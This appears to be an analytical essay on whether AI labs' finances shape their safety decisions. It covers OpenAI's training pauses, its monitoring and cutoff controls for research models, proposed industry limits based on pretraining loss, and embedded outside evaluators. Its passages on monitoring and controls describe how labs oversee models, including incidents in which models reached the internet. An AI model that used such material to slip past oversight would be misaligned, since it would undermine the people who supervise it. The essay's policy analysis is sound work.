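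OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the rules that came out of the two pauses. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Frontier models are trained without live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that a training run stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The decision to give that order is slower, and under the August rules it could take an hour from the first sign of trouble.

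### What the pauses cost

OpenAI has described the cost of its pauses without giving a figure, writing in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and in November of "a real competitive cost". By a rough calculation, leaving a 1-gigawatt campus completely idle for two weeks would waste between $270 million and $450 million, depending on how long its chips last. OpenAI may have idled much more or much less capacity than that, and some of the chips must have gone to other work.

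Compute was also scarce. Siddiqui reports that demand for Astra led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September. A lab this short of compute can sell much of what a pause frees, so this is when pausing costs it least. OpenAI has shown that a lab with huge commitments can pause for a week or two when it has more customers than it can serve. Nobody has yet seen a lab face the same choice with idle chips and falling sales.

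The lasting safeguards may cost more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference (running of models) being monitored. If a lab used 30 percent of its compute for runs that needed monitoring, the monitoring would take another 6 percent of the lab's total, all year round. Researchers have to choose between monitoring a model and running more models, and in a shortage the chips used for monitoring could have earned money instead. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI will not pass this cost directly to customers. In a glut the same monitoring would be cheap, so labs would have one less excuse for skipping it.

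Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause. Both companies were slowing some releases, but neither was stopping. OpenAI paused both times in response to an accident, and neither pause concerned the threshold for self-improvement. The pauses are good evidence that a lab under financial pressure will stop to repair its security, but much weaker evidence that it would stop because its research had become too automated.

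### Proposals for joint limits

Both labs say that other developers would have to join a longer slowdown. By August all the leading AI companies had signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and in October OpenAI called for agreements among labs and government measures to change labs' incentives. In November Jakub Pachocki made a more specific proposal, that labs agree on limits measured by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

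Training usually begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that after this stage OpenAI tests its models on private code kept out of training and records the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, uncertainty fell from the equivalent of choosing among about 2.7 equally likely fragments to choosing among about 2.1. Under the chief scientist's proposal, labs would not cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

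On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed limits on how far AI can surpass human intelligence. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender humanity's control over its future, and argued that labs need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

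Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's loss figures but objected that each lab tests on its own code, so nobody can compare the scores. He also showed that loss doesn't capture capability gained after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scores 142.5. A limit on pretraining alone would therefore encourage labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned "may be a more dangerous path".

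Kaplan's objection matters more for a lab with compute to spare. If an agreement limited pretraining, a lab with long contracts would still owe rent on the chips it had planned to use for pretraining. It would therefore have an incentive to move those chips to work the agreement didn't cover, and reinforcement learning and automated research into better methods would be obvious choices. An agreement that covered all research would avoid this, but a lab short of cash might be unable to keep to it.

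Kaplan also raised the idea of evaluators who work inside the labs, which OpenAI had already begun to arrange. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names the outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards on site as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, with agreed procedures for disputes and publication. Embedded evaluators could notice a lab giving its researchers less time to study test results, a change that no published framework would reveal.

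### Money and safety decisions side by side

If money drove the labs' safety decisions, the timing of those decisions should be related to the labs' finances. The table lists the main events at Anthropic and OpenAI but leaves out most private funding rounds.

| Date | Money and compute | Safety decisions |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | OpenAI revises its framework |
| October–November 2025 | OpenAI reorganises as a public benefit corporation, and Altman puts its commitments at about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic announces a large data centre expansion | – |
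| February 2026 | – | Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone (24 February) |
| May–June 2026 | Anthropic signs its SpaceX contract, reaches a $965 billion valuation and files confidentially to sell shares | Anthropic sets out conditions for a joint pause (4 June) |
| July 2026 | – | Anthropic narrows its threshold for automated research (8 July) |
| August 2026 | – | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training (18 August) |
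| September 2026 | OpenAI runs short of compute and halts new Pro subscriptions | OpenAI rates Astra Critical (1 September) and pauses its most capable models (from 20 September) |
| October 2026 | Anthropic publishes its prospectus and agrees to pay SpaceX more | OpenAI resumes work (1 October) |
| November 2026 | Anthropic receives $91.6 billion from its public offering | Anthropic warns investors that it may soon reach its threshold. OpenAI admits outside assessors (16 November) and proposes shared limits (30 November) |
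| December 2026 | – | Anthropic replies to OpenAI's proposal (4 December) |

A reader could find almost any pattern in these dates. If a lab has five financing events spread evenly over a year, they are 73 days apart, so every safety decision falls within 37 days of a financing event even if the two are unrelated. Adding the missing funding rounds would shorten these gaps further. A long gap would not rule out financial influence either, because managers can prepare for a share sale many months ahead.

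The order of events can still count against some explanations. Anthropic dropped its promise three months before it filed to sell shares and before it signed with SpaceX, so neither can have forced the change. OpenAI described $1.4 trillion in commitments nine months before its first pause, and those commitments did not prevent the pause.

Whether a lab loosened or tightened its rules is more informative than when it did so. If debt made labs careless, the loosest decisions should come from the lab with the weakest finances, when money was tightest. But Anthropic loosened its rules while its finances were improving, and OpenAI, which made heavy losses in 2025, tightened its rules and stopped work twice. The comparison covers only two companies, and an accident at one of them explains most of the difference. It also includes only decisions that the labs chose to publish, so a manager's decision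 to cut a month of testing from an internal model to save money would not appear in the table.

### Labs with and without a rich parent

Google DeepMind offers a better test, because Alphabet's profits fund it. If debt were the main cause of haste, DeepMind should have stricter rules than its rivals and less need for an exception based on what those rivals do. Its rules have included such an exception since February 2025, when Alphabet was paying for its chips out of profits and still had plenty of cash to return to shareholders. Fear of creditors therefore cannot explain the exception, but competition can, because a lab with a rich parent loses as much as any other if a rival gets ahead.

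The frameworks may also be similar because labs have borrowed from one another's documents. GovAI notes that these frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union, and companies that answer to the same regulators will tend to write similar rules, however much debt they have. GovAI also worries that other labs will weaken their commitments now that Anthropic has done so, which would make the rules more alike for another reason unrelated to debt.

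Comparing how fast the labs automate would provide stronger evidence, but nobody can do so yet because METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. Researchers would need the same measurement at DeepMind, such as the change in its pace of progress since late 2025 and the share of that change due to AI. If DeepMind had doubled its pace as well, competition or belief in the technology would be enough to explain the haste, without debt. If DeepMind had sped up much less with models of similar ability, financial pressure would explain more of the haste, although caution or a shortage of chips within Google could also account for the difference.

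Pauses are a poor basis for ranking the labs. A lab that has had no accidents has no reason for the kind of pause OpenAI announced, and a lab that discovers its accidents late will appear to have had none until it finds them. It would be more useful to compare one lab's behavior before and after a change in its finances. OpenAI would be a good candidate if its revenue stopped growing with years left on its take-or-pay contracts, and so would Anthropic once it had spent most of its cash. Outsiders could then see whether the lab kept or revised its 30-minute rule, its monitoring budget and its reviews of internal models.
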